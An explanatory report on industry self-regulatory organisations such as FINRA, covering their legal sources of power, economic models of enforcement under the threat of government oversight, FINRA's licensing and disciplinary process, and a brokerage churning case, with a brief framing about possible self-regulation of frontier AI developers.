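# Industry self-regulatory organisations: how they license, punish and refer members, and whether the design could work for frontier AI

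## What a self-regulatory organisation is and where its power comes from

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members, which are firms or people working in that industry. It typically decides whom to admit, inspects members' work and punishes rule-breaking with anything from a warning or a fine to expulsion. In the United States, stockbrokers, futures traders, power companies, nuclear operators and racehorse trainers all answer to such bodies. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which in March 2026 oversaw more than 3,250 brokerage firms and some 625,000 registered representatives, the people licensed to sell securities for those firms.

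Legislators have usually had practical reasons for leaving regulation in private hands. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, reviewed those reasons in its *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004). Congress thought direct federal policing of the securities business would be too expensive, and it wanted people who understood trading practices to be closely involved in writing and enforcing the rules. The release also acknowledges the standing objection that a self-regulatory organisation serves the commercial interests of the firms it regulates. The practical reasons and the objection now both figure in the debate over artificial intelligence. According to a Cato Institute essay, developers and lawmakers have rallied behind the idea of a "FINRA for AI".

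### What sets an SRO apart

There is no internationally agreed definition of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). In *Self-Regulation in Financial Markets*, Skiles (2006) surveyed SROs for the International Council of Securities Associations, an industry group, and identified eight features they shared. All of them pursued public aims such as investor protection, wrote rules, monitored compliance, disciplined violators, gave the industry a meaningful part in governance and managed conflicts between their commercial and regulatory work. The other two features are more restrictive. A government regulator actively supervised each SRO, and the SRO's authority came from a statute or from that regulator.

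That definition fits the financial bodies in the survey, but it leaves out the chemical industry's safety programme and the advertising industry's complaints body, neither of which gets any power from a law. A legal reference article on FindLaw uses a broader definition, in which "self" means only that the constraint is collective and does not come directly from government. The rules can range from formally binding ones to norms enforced by nothing more than ostracism. The broader definition is more useful to anyone designing a new body, because they have to decide whether to seek a statute at all.

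Even in the wide sense, an SRO differs from several similar organisations in who writes the rules, who inspects, who punishes or who can overrule the result.

A trade association represents its industry. It may publish a code of conduct, but it seldom inspects members against the code or punishes anyone. Investment houses founded the Investment Bankers' Association of America in 1912 with the stated aim of improving standards. It had no enforcement power, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. One organisation can be both a trade association and a regulator. The Investment Dealers Association of Canada was both for decades, but gave up its trade association role in 2006, partly because of a perception that it could not protect the public while also representing dealers. Japan's securities dealers kept both roles in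 one body, Skiles reports, but in 2004 separated the two operations and put the regulatory one under an independent board that includes public representatives.

A technical standards body writes rules but does not enforce them. Some members of the committee of SROs behind IOSCO's *Model for Effective Regulation* (2000) came close to this type, since they drafted codes of conduct and standard contracts without any formal regulatory status. (IOSCO, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, is the worldwide association of securities regulators.) A certifier inspects a firm or product, usually against a standard that someone else wrote, and its main penalty is to refuse or withdraw the certificate. How much this harms the firm depends on whether buyers or the law require a certificate.

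A government agency may write rules, inspect and punish, but it does so with public authority and answers to courts and a legislature. A full SRO is a private body that does the same things, often under an agency that can overrule it. Some bodies count as SROs without having all of these powers. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which Congress provided for in 1975, only writes rules for dealers in the bonds of US states and cities, while FINRA, the SEC and the banking regulators enforce them.

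### Four sources of power

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) has no police force, so it can enforce its rules only if members who defy it have something to lose. Its power over them can come from a contract, control of access to a market, government recognition or a statute.

Contract is the oldest of these. The Stock Exchange in London issued its first rulebook in 1812, and it could fine members who broke the rules and keep non-members off its premises. This authority came from the traders, who accepted it as a condition of joining, and not from government. Skiles explains that they had reason to accept it because the law in both England and New York prohibited some of the transactions then common on the exchanges. If a counterparty defaulted on one of these, a trader could not get a remedy in court and had to rely on the exchange's own procedure for settling disputes. An SRO can also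 usually amend a rulebook faster than a legislature can amend a law, and a contract can apply across borders where statutory powers do not, as IOSCO points out. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and members can resign.

A gatekeeper, meaning a firm or body whose refusal to deal shuts others out of a market, can make membership of a self-regulatory organisation worth having even for firms that dislike the rules. Section 15A of the U.S. Securities Exchange Act permits this kind of pressure. A registered association of securities dealers may forbid its members to give any non-member dealer better prices, commissions or terms than the general public gets, while members can still give one another a dealer's discount. The non-member therefore buys at retail and competes with firms that buy at wholesale. Congress had to permit the arrangement, but members enforce it by refusing the discount,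 and no official takes action against the non-member. A cartel could use the same method, and the same section prohibits association rules that fix commissions or minimum profits.

Government recognition adds a public authority that can step in if needed. When Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, the stock exchanges had long had what Jennings calls a system of internal government for admitting members and regulating their conduct. Congress kept that system and required the exchanges to register with the new SEC. To register, an exchange needed rules for expelling, suspending or disciplining members, according to the SEC staff's *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015). Otherwise, it could adopt any rule that did not conflict with the Act.

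At a dinner of stock exchange firms in New York on 20 May 1938, William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said that the exchanges would take the lead and government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded and well oiled, in the hope of never having to use it. The shotgun stands for a backstop, the public power that applies if an SRO fails to act or a member defies it.

Douglas also had a practical motive. To prove that a pool (a group of traders acting together to move a price) had manipulated a stock, his staff had to collect facts from hundreds of brokerage offices and then give the accused a full hearing. He was convinced that the exchanges and the SEC could do the job much more effectively together, and he looked forward to a day when the exchange's own policing left the SEC little to do. His reasoning assumes that the exchange wants to police its members. If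 it does not, the threat helps only when the exchange believes the government would notice the failure and act.

Delegation by statute gives an SRO the most power, and FINRA is the standard example. FINRA is a private corporation, but federal law requires brokers to join an SRO, which for firms that do business with the public means FINRA. Under section 15A, it must discipline members for breaking federal securities law as well as its own rules. Its sanctions include expulsion, suspension, limits on a firm's activities, fines, censure and bars, which prohibit a person from working for any member firm. According to the Cato Institute essay, few brokers can do business without FINRA membership, so expulsion may shut them out of the industry. The statute also requires FINRA to admit, in general, any registered broker or dealer whom the law does not disqualify. Most changes to its rules need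 SEC approval under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*.

People use "self-regulation" for all four arrangements, which causes confusion. The Professional Standards Councils' *Regulatory Structures* (2021), an Australian guide, uses "co-regulation" only for cases where a professional association has a formal legislated role. FINRA would be a co-regulator by that definition, but American law calls it a self-regulatory organisation. Congress authorised FINRA, brokers must join it and a federal agency can overrule it, so its record is much weaker evidence of how well an industry could police itself through a voluntary body than through one with similar legal backing.

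### How US securities self-regulation took shape

FINRA's origins go back to the Buttonwood Agreement, a private agreement that New York brokers negotiated in 1792. It created the city's first organised stock market and bound its signatories to give one another preference in trading. The organisation that became the New York Stock Exchange adopted a constitution in 1817 and detailed by-laws in 1820, and state law regulated it only lightly. After the crash of 1929, congressional hearings showed how poorly the Exchange had investigated market manipulation, and Congress then passed the 1934 Act.

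That Act did not provide an SRO for dealers who traded "over the counter", meaning directly with each other and with customers instead of on an exchange. These dealers tried weaker arrangements before they got a statute of their own. The 1912 association had no means of enforcement. In 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law, let industries write codes of conduct with legal force. The investment bankers wrote one, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935. A voluntary successor, the Investment Bankers Conference, followed in 1936, but only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 securities dealers joined it, according to the SEC. The SEC concluded that the Conference was not regulating the market effectively, and that the SEC could not practicably do the job itself. One early commissioner compared the task to building a structure out of sand, because no organisation held the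 dealers together.

The industry's leaders and the SEC then agreed that an association needed official legal status, and Congress provided it in the Maloney Act of 1938, which added section 15A to the Exchange Act. Congress defended the choice largely on grounds of cost. Its committees argued that regulation by government alone would have required a much bigger SEC with more branch offices, and "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation of business conduct by law".

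The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the new section on 7 August 1939. It was soon censuring, fining and expelling members, as FINRA's *Our History* records. Many dealers stayed out at first, even though NASD members could now deny outsiders the trade discount. By the end of 1939 the NASD had 2,616 member firms, compared with the 6,000 dealers in the earlier count. Congress did not make membership of a registered association compulsory for most brokers until 1983.

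*Memories of Bill Cary* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) reports that self-regulation at the American Stock Exchange had almost completely collapsed by 1961. An SEC study in the early 1960s called for stronger governance at SROs generally. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 let the SEC initiate SRO rules as well as approve them, gave it a larger role in discipline and required SROs to put outside representatives on their boards, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Secure Place in an Unfamiliar World*. Congress kept the SROs because it doubted that the government could do the work directly on such a scale.

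FINRA was formed through a merger in 2007. Stock exchanges had started becoming for-profit companies, and a for-profit exchange that regulated brokers would be regulating its own competitors. *SIFMA gives nod of approval to NASD and NYSE Regulation merger* (Langton, 2007) reports that the securities firms' trade association had pressed for a merger of regulators since 2000 for this reason. On 26 July 2007 the SEC approved combining the NASD with the part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm that supervised member firms. It expected one rulebook and one enforcement system to replace two of each. The rest of the Exchange's regulatory arm continued to oversee trading there.

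Congress can take back the powers it has given an SRO, a risk that a body based only on contract does not face in the same form. A bill introduced in April 2025 would transfer FINRA's powers to write rules, examine firms and enforce to the SEC, though it had seen little action by the time of a House hearing in March 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. There is also pressure for more industry control. FINRA's by-laws give public members more seats on its board than industry members, but the Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

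### Eight bodies compared

The table compares FINRA with seven other schemes. For bodies with statutory power, the last column lists the authority that reviews their decisions. For the others, it lists the public authority that backs the scheme or receives referrals. An SRO makes a referral when it formally passes a case or evidence to a public authority.

| Body | Source of power | Heaviest sanction | Where cases go |
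|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA): US brokers | Statute | Expulsion of a firm; bar on a person | SEC |
| National Futures Association (NFA): US futures and derivatives firms | Statute | Expulsion of a firm; bar on a person | Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC): operators of the power grid | Statute, in the US | Fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission |
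| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA): US thoroughbred racing | Statute | Lifetime ban from racing | Federal Trade Commission |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO): US nuclear plants | Contract, reinforced by an insurer that requires membership | Loss of membership, which puts insurance at risk | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as backstop |
| Panel on Takeovers and Mergers (the UK Takeover Panel): company takeovers | Market access from 1968; statute since 2006 | "Cold-shouldering": regulated firms must refuse to act for the offender in a takeover | Takeover Appeal Board for appeals; Financial Conduct Authority for referrals |
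| National Advertising Division (NAD): US national advertising | Voluntary participation with a government backstop | Public referral to a regulator | Usually the Federal Trade Commission |
| Responsible Care: chemical companies' safety and environmental programme | Contract, as a condition of joining the trade association | Expulsion from the association | No designated authority |

Expulsion appears in several rows, but its effect varies greatly. A broker that FINRA expels may lose its whole business, while a chemical company outside Responsible Care can keep making chemicals. NERC relies on fines, presumably because it is hard to disconnect a power company from the grid it helps to run. The National Advertising Division cannot impose fines, but it can refer an advertiser that ignores it to the Federal Trade Commission, whose response the advertiser cannot be sure of.

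## When an industry has reason to police itself strictly

An SRO's power to fine or expel members achieves little if the SRO is reluctant to use it. Members fund the SRO and usually help govern it, so a designer should first check whether members would gain or lose from strict enforcement.

### What members stand to gain

In some industries, firms share a reputation. Customers and legislators often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm can reduce sales or lead to new laws for all of them. Nuclear operators are the usual example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that companies developing the most capable AI models face a similar problem, because an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident would damage the whole industry's reputation.

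A shared reputation makes each firm want the others to be careful, but gives it less reason to be careful itself. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and each can take a safety measure that costs it $5 million and spares the industry $20 million in expected losses, or $2 million per firm. No firm will take the measure alone, because it would pay $5 million to save itself $2 million. If all ten take it, each pays $5 million and avoids $20 million in losses. But a firm that skips the measure while the other nine take it avoids $18 million at no cost.

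Economists call such a firm a free rider. The temptation to free ride is probably greatest for weak firms, which must spend the most to reach the standard and have the least reputation of their own to lose. The chemical industry's safety programme had this problem.

An SRO can remove the temptation to skip the measure by punishing firms that do. A firm may then support strict rules because they also bind its rivals. *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation*, a theoretical paper about people with altruistic motives, concludes that organisations that enforce commitments can extend self-regulation further than those that only award labels or certificates. But an SRO cannot punish a firm that never joins, and most American securities dealers stayed out of the voluntary body of 1936.

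Firms may also police themselves to avoid government regulation, and they sometimes succeed without an enforcement body. When Suijs et al. (2019) studied corporate reporting on social responsibility, most of it was still voluntary, and companies had so far avoided regulation of it. But where free riders are a problem, firms that want to forestall a law may need an SRO to make other firms comply.

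Members' support for an SRO does not prove that customers benefit from it. Customers can punish a firm they distrust by taking their business elsewhere, but they may also punish an honest firm that was unlucky. An investigation is more precise because it leads to a penalty only if the investigator finds fraud. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, showed that an SRO's investigations can displace punishment by customers, which may leave members better off and customers worse off.

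### A model of the government's threat

In an earlier paper, *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty modelled how strictly an SRO would enforce its rules if it cared only about its members. The model has four players: customers, agents such as brokers, the agents' SRO, and the government. A customer hires an agent to make an investment but can't see the result, so when the investment does well, the agent can report that it did badly and keep the difference.

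The SRO decides what share of bad reports to investigate and how heavily to punish agents who lied. It aims to maximise the combined welfare of the agents, while the government aims to maximise that of the customers. Government investigations cost more than the SRO's because officials have less access to information about the business. Customers pay for all investigations.

An agent will stay honest for fear of a penalty or for the sake of a reward. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, call these the whip and the carrot. The whip works only if somebody investigates. The carrot is a success fee, which the agent receives after reporting a good result. If *p* is the chance of an investigation and *u* is the value that an agent places on a sum of money, the agent stays honest when

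*u*(success fee) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *u*(amount the agent could hide).

The right-hand side assumes that an agent who lies and is investigated ends up with nothing. As *p* falls, the fee has to rise. Competition among agents cannot bring the fee down, because a customer who paid less would give the agent a reason to cheat. An SRO therefore raises its members' income by investigating rarely. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* concludes that control over enforcement gives substantial market power to agents who would otherwise compete. In the model, agents do not cheat, but customers pay higher fees because enforcement is lax.

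The SRO does not want enforcement to be too weak either, because the resulting high fees drive away customers who have better uses for their money. It investigates at the rate that gives members the best combination of high fees and many customers.

Van Koten and Ortmann assigned numbers to the model for a laboratory experiment. In their main version, an investment returns 200 with 25% probability and 20 otherwise. An investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40. The table gives their payoffs, along with the fees and shares of customers that their assumptions imply. Members' and customers' payoffs are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a column.

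| Who investigates, and what share of bad reports | Success fee | Customers who invest | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| SRO, 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| SRO, 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |
| Government, 67% | 20 | 35% | 8 | 6 |

Left alone, the SRO would choose an investigation rate of 32%, which is best for members. Customers would prefer 67%. If the government can investigate too, it looks at the SRO's rate and makes up any shortfall from the rate it would choose on its own, which here is also 67%. When it does, customers have to pay for expensive government investigations, and some leave. In the experiment's simplified version, members' payoff falls from 17 to 10 if the SRO stays at 32% and the government steps in. If the SRO goes to 67% itself, the government does nothing and members get 11. The SRO therefore does just enough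 to pre-empt the government. Members are worse off than they would be without the threat of government investigation, while customers' payoff rises from 7 to 13.

This result holds only if the government would investigate more often than the SRO would choose to on its own. If a rate of 32% or less would satisfy the government, its threat does not change how often the SRO investigates.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the prediction on 168 participants in Prague, who played the SRO or the government over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Those who played the government nearly always chose the best reply. Those who played the SRO had more trouble because they had to foresee that reply. The participants could see the payoffs, so the experiment is evidence that many people can find the pre-emptive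 move when they know its payoff. It is much weaker evidence about real SROs, whose directors have to guess how a government would respond.

The model also covers only harm to customers, who can offer a higher fee for honesty or take their money elsewhere. People who live near a chemical plant can do neither. If violations mainly harm outsiders like them, lax enforcement may drive away few customers and is likely to lead to more violations instead of higher fees, which makes the threat from government even more important.

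### How much enforcement deters a violation

Without a success fee, the calculation is simpler. A firm that cares only about expected profit will not gain from a violation if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the violation.

Suppose an SRO's maximum penalty costs a firm $40 million. If the SRO detects 10% of violations, the expected penalty is $4 million, which deters violations worth up to that amount. Now suppose the government would step in if the detection rate were below 20%. The SRO raises its rate to 20% and deters violations worth up to $8 million. A violation worth $10 million still pays, because deterring it takes a rate of 25%. The government could demand that rate, or the SRO could keep its rate at 20% and raise the maximum penalty to $50 million.

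The chance of detecting a violation is usually lower than the inspection rate, because inspectors miss some violations. An SRO that inspects 20% of its members and finds half of the violations there detects only 10% of all violations.

Deterrence likewise depends on the penalty a firm expects to pay. *Money Penalties*, a US General Accounting Office report that used data from the 1990s, found that violators had paid in full only 67% of the fines imposed by the National Association of Securities Dealers and 54% of those imposed by the National Futures Association. Officials at both bodies said they did not expect to collect some fines, especially large ones for the worst conduct. Some violators left the industry to avoid paying. If the firm in the illustration thinks it has an even chance of avoiding the $40 million penalty after being caught, a 20% detection rate deters only violations worth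 up to $4 million.

### Starting gently and escalating

A heavy maximum penalty does little to deter small violations if members doubt that the SRO would use it. An SRO that can only expel members will hesitate to expel one for filing a report late. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a graduated approach, illustrated by an "enforcement pyramid". Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes the steps. At the base, the regulator explains a rule's purpose and tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it moves to warning letters or civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence.

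An SRO cannot bring criminal charges, so its own enforcement pyramid might run from advice and warnings through fines and suspension to expulsion. Referring a member to a public authority can add a further step beyond the SRO's own powers.

Gentle measures depend on severe ones, because a firm has more reason to listen to advice if it knows that ignoring it will lead to harsher treatment. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) argues that a tough last resort puts so much pressure on firms to settle matters earlier that the regulator rarely has to use it. But the regulator must be able to use it. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, Braithwaite (2005) concedes that this "big stick" is expensive and requires a capable state. Where public enforcement fails, he suggests letting whistle-blowers prosecute their own companies and keep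 25% of the penalty.

The pyramid is hard to reconcile with the deterrence condition. According to *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, enforcement under the pyramid always begins at the bottom. A firm that expects only a talking-to for its first offence has little to fear from committing it. This may be acceptable for minor or repeated violations, because the firm will face the regulator again and the penalties will grow. But it is a poor deterrent when a single violation can bring the firm a large gain or cause irreversible harm. In such cases, an SRO should be able to go straight to a severe sanction.

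Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists later research as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. He chose the research himself, so the list is better read as a case for his theory than as a neutral assessment.

### Doing only enough to keep government away

Critics object that an SRO under threat will do only the minimum needed to keep government out. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, it does just that, but customers are still better off because the minimum is the rate of investigation the government would have chosen, and the SRO provides it more cheaply. The objection is stronger if the government would accept a low rate or cannot see what the SRO actually does.

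The rate the government would accept depends partly on its own costs. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the cost of a government investigation from 40 to 55, the rate the government would choose on its own fell from 67% to 54%, and the SRO could then lower its rate to 54% as well. If an agency loses staff or expertise, private enforcement may therefore weaken along with the agency's own.

The model also assumes that the government can observe the SRO's true rate before it acts. Van Koten (2018) dropped that assumption in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, and pre-emption no longer worked. Suppose the SRO announces a rate of 67% and the government believes it. The SRO can secretly drop to 32% and raise its members' payoff from 11 to 17. A government that expects this will add investigations of its own, and the SRO then does better by not investigating at all. The government ends up doing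 all the investigating, as in the bottom row of the table, and both sides are worse off than if the SRO had kept to the rate it announced. In a laboratory test with 216 participants, 75–85% of pairs reached the predicted outcome by the last few rounds.

Van Koten proposes that the government check whether the SRO carries out its announced policy and punish it if it does not. He thinks this supervision can be fairly light. In the published version of the study, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021), he notes that some scholars consider the SEC's supervision of FINRA so invasive that it has made FINRA bureaucratic and inflexible.

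A supervising agency can look for signs that an SRO is doing only the minimum. One sign is inspections and penalties that rise when legislators threaten a new law and fall when the threat passes. Another is that the SRO completes fewer inspections than it announced. The agency can also inspect a random sample of members itself and count the violations that the SRO missed or failed to pursue. If journalists, whistle-blowers or accidents regularly reveal serious violations, the SRO is probably not looking very hard.

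The number of penalties is harder to interpret. A low number may mean that members obey the rules, that the SRO settles most cases by persuasion, or that it hides violations. Van Koten cites earlier theoretical work that found SROs have an incentive to hide them. Sundararajan and Cohen, who drew on self-regulation in industries from nuclear power to cotton supply, consider it essential that an SRO show it can enforce its rules and be clearly seen as independent and legitimate. Perhaps the most convincing way to show enforcement ability is to punish a powerful member for a violation the government was unlikely to discover, because fear of government intervention would not explain the punishment.

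## Licensing, inspecting and punishing members: the US securities system

Section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act requires most brokers to join FINRA. The main exception is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. A broker that refuses to show FINRA its books therefore risks losing its right to do business.

### Entry

A new firm must show FINRA that it has enough capital, workable systems and people who can supervise its sales staff. In 2025, 98 firms joined and 163 left, which brought the total down to 3,184, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

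Brokers also register individually. The firm that wants to employ them files a form with their employment, disciplinary and criminal history. They must usually pass a general examination on the securities industry and another for their particular job. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts more than 322,000 qualification examinations in 2025, about a third of them for other bodies such as the National Futures Association. When a broker leaves, the firm must file a second form giving the reason, so later employers can see if the broker lost the job for cheating customers.

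Federal law keeps some people out of the securities industry through "statutory disqualification". The grounds include a felony conviction in the past ten years, certain court injunctions, and a bar or expulsion by an SRO. Anyone FINRA bars is therefore disqualified at other securities SROs.

A disqualified firm can ask FINRA for permission to remain a member, and a firm can also ask to employ a disqualified person. FINRA's web page of rulings, *Adjudications & Decisions*, lists eight such cases between late August and late November 2024, including ones involving Guggenheim Securities and Northwestern Mutual's brokerage. FINRA approved all eight. This exception means a large firm with many customers can stay open after a single legal violation, but it also makes the statutory barrier depend on FINRA's judgement.

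### How FINRA finds violations

FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025. It has about 3,200 members, so this averages roughly one examination per firm every three years, but FINRA selects firms by risk, and some wait much longer. It has moved some firms from a four-year to a six-year examination cycle, according to Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026), a blog post by a compliance software company.

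Routine examinations catch some misconduct. ThinkAdvisor's *Rep Churned Senior Business Owner's Account, Violated Reg BI* (2024) describes one at the brokerage Spartan Capital that led FINRA to a broker who had traded excessively in an elderly customer's account. FINRA suspended him for five months. But examiners can also miss a lot. The president of Craig Scott Capital, a New York brokerage whose case appears below, said the firm had received a "spotless" routine examination while its brokers were already draining customers' accounts.

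Most of FINRA's inquiries start from a specific suspicion. In 2025 it conducted more than 6,500 "for cause" examinations or investigations, including those still open at the end of the year, and reviewed about 15,000 investor complaints. But complaints often come late. Four customers of Craig Scott Capital testified that they learned what they were paying only after all or nearly all the trading was over. Two heard it from their lawyers, one from FINRA's staff and one from another customer.

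Market surveillance can detect misconduct that nobody has complained about. FINRA's systems process an average of 885 billion market events a day and search them for patterns that suggest manipulation or insider trading. They are probably less useful for catching a broker who overcharges a few customers, because each trade may look ordinary.

Under Rule 4530(b), a firm must also tell FINRA when it concludes that it has broken certain laws or rules. In March 2026 FINRA announced a pilot programme that lets some of these firms complete an internal review on an agreed timetable before FINRA opens a formal investigation (National Law Review, *FINRA Enhancing Enforcement*, 2026). The pilot excludes some cases, particularly those where investors or markets are still being harmed. It may encourage firms to report violations, but it also lets them write the first account of what went wrong.

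### Rule 8210

FINRA's main investigative power is Rule 8210, which requires member firms and the people who work for them to hand over records and testify under oath. FINRA cannot subpoena anyone else, so if it needs a customer's testimony or a telephone company's records, it has to ask for them or leave the matter to a public authority that can compel them.

The penalty for defying the rule has to be severe. If it were lighter than the penalty for fraud, a broker who had committed fraud would do better to say nothing. FINRA's guidelines therefore make a bar the standard sanction for an untruthful answer, absent mitigating circumstances. A broker cannot easily avoid questions by resigning, because FINRA generally keeps jurisdiction over people for two years after they leave.

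Member firms have long complained that these requests are too broad. FINRA commissioned an outside review of its enforcement programme from Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner. They proposed that senior staff approve requests, that a neutral decision-maker hear objections to them, and that FINRA stop investigating some violations more than five years old, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. Eckert and Paredes (2026) acknowledge in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* that their proposals rest on personal judgement and dozens of meetings, which included investor advocates as well as the industry, and not on an analysis of cases. Nobody has measured how often requests are excessive, or how many investigations a right to object would delay.

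### From investigation to decision

Examiners and investigators can close a case without action, or FINRA can send a Cautionary Action Letter, an informal warning. Examiners and investigators refer more serious cases to the Enforcement Department, which now offers the firm an introductory meeting, updates it at least every 90 days and discusses the evidence with it before proposing a charge. If the staff still intend to bring a case, they send a Wells notice setting out the likely charges, and the firm generally has 30 days to respond.

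A firm or broker can settle by signing a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent. The signer accepts FINRA's findings and a sanction, and waives the right to a hearing and an appeal. In a typical entry in FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025), the Boston firm Hoopoe Capital Markets accepted a censure and a $20,000 fine "without admitting or denying" the findings.

Settlement saves both sides the cost of a hearing, but no panel tests the evidence or the size of the penalty. A law firm's client alert, Mondaq's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review*, says that FINRA's staff may demand fines far above the recommended range from medium-sized and large firms, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and justify them by citing earlier settlements. Lawyers who defend such firms have an interest in saying so, but Eckert and Paredes recommended that FINRA apply its guidelines to settlements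 and not use past settlements as the main reason for exceeding them.

If the case does not settle, Enforcement files a complaint with FINRA's Office of Hearing Officers. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs the three-person panel that hears the evidence. The other two members come mainly from a pool of current and former industry committee members, which gives the panel practical knowledge of the business but also gives people from the industry a majority.

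The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee of industry and non-industry members. The Council can also take up a case on its own initiative, and it can increase or reduce a sanction. Its decision is FINRA's final decision unless the board of governors intervenes. The respondent can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court.

A panel's sanction does not take effect while the Council considers an appeal, although a hearing officer can impose interim restrictions. A further appeal to the SEC delays fines and temporary suspensions, but not bars or expulsions. For example, FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) reports that the Utah brokerage Wilson-Davis appealed to the SEC against a $490,000 fine, and one of its officers appealed against a $25,000 fine and a six-month suspension. Those penalties could not take effect before the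 SEC's decision.

### The expedited route

FINRA uses a faster procedure for violations it can establish without a long hearing, such as ignoring a request for information or failing to pay a customer who has won an arbitration award. It sends the broker notice of a suspension, which normally begins 21 days later unless the broker complies or asks for a hearing. A broker suspended for withholding information who does not seek reinstatement within three months of the notice is automatically barred.

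Any hearing deals with a narrow question. In a FINRA decision of March 2025, a broker who had not paid an arbitration award argued that he could not afford to. The hearing officer found that he had failed to prove he was unable to make even a meaningful part-payment. Brokers bear the burden of proof because they know their own finances better than FINRA does.

FINRA can also seek a temporary cease-and-desist order when waiting for a full hearing would expose customers to harm. Its power to expel firms through expedited proceedings is more contested. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court in 2024 barred FINRA from expelling the firm this way before the SEC could review the decision.

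### How the guidelines set a penalty

FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council publishes *Sanction Guidelines*, which recommend ranges of sanctions for common violations. The guidelines state that the ranges are "not intended to be absolute", so a panel can go above or below them if it explains why. According to the law firm Katten, a 2022 revision set different ranges for small and larger firms and removed a $310,000 ceiling on fines for serious violations.

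A panel starts with the range for the violation, then weighs aggravating and mitigating factors. Aggravating factors include intent or recklessness, a long pattern of misconduct, harm to customers and the prospect of personal gain. Admitting the violation or repaying customers before FINRA discovered it counts in a broker's favour. A previous disciplinary record increases the sanction, but FINRA gives no credit for a clean record because it expects one of everyone.

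Churning is excessive trading in a customer's account, done intentionally or recklessly to earn commissions. An older version of FINRA's guideline *Churning or Excessive Trading* recommended a fine of $5,000 to $110,000 and a suspension. The March 2017 edition recommended that panels strongly consider a bar if the misconduct was reckless or intentional.

A panel calculates restitution separately. It can order the respondent to repay customers, and FINRA's *General Principles Applicable to All Sanction Determinations* base the amount on the proven loss. If the firm has already compensated the customer, the panel can order the broker to reimburse the firm.

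### A case from start to finish

Craig Taddonio and a partner founded Craig Scott Capital in 2012. Junior brokers phoned strangers and persuaded them to make a first trade. Senior brokers, including Edward Beyn, then took over the accounts and pressed the customers for more money and more trading. Most of the facts below come from the SEC's opinion reviewing the case, *Edward Beyn and Craig S. Taddonio* (2023).

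The firm charged a visible fee of $99 per trade. It also added a markup, the difference between what it paid for a share and what it charged the customer, but the trade confirmation did not state the total. One confirmation listed a "commission equivalent" of $0.77990 per share. The customer had to multiply that by the 3,200 shares in the trade to find the extra charge of $2,495.68, and the form did not explain that this was necessary.

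The SEC uses two measures to judge whether trading is excessive. The cost-to-equity ratio is the percentage by which an account would have to grow in a year to cover its trading costs. The turnover rate is the number of times a year that the broker replaces the whole portfolio. A ratio above 20% or a turnover rate of 6 generally indicates excessive trading. The table shows four of the nine accounts that Beyn handled for six customers.

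| Customer's account | Period | Net loss | Trading costs | Cost-to-equity ratio | Turnover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of an alloy company, 72 | April–July 2014 | $65,986 | $65,803 | 573% | 189 |
| Owner of a small construction company, 65 | March 2012–August 2013 | $231,337 | $188,705 | 71% | 19 |
| Co-owner of a school-building company, 72 (retirement account) | April 2012–December 2013 | $786,887 | $599,058 | 34% | 11 |
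| His business partner, 69 (retirement account) | April 2012–July 2014 | $985,000 | $426,689 | 18% | 8 |
| All nine accounts | | $2,911,692 | $1,770,014 | | |

In the third row, for example, costs of $599,058 over about 21 months come to roughly $342,000 a year. The ratio of 34% implies an average balance of about $1 million, so Beyn's investments had to gain about $342,000 a year before the customer made anything. The fourth account had a ratio slightly under 20%, but the SEC still found the trading excessive because turnover was high and costs had accumulated for more than two years.

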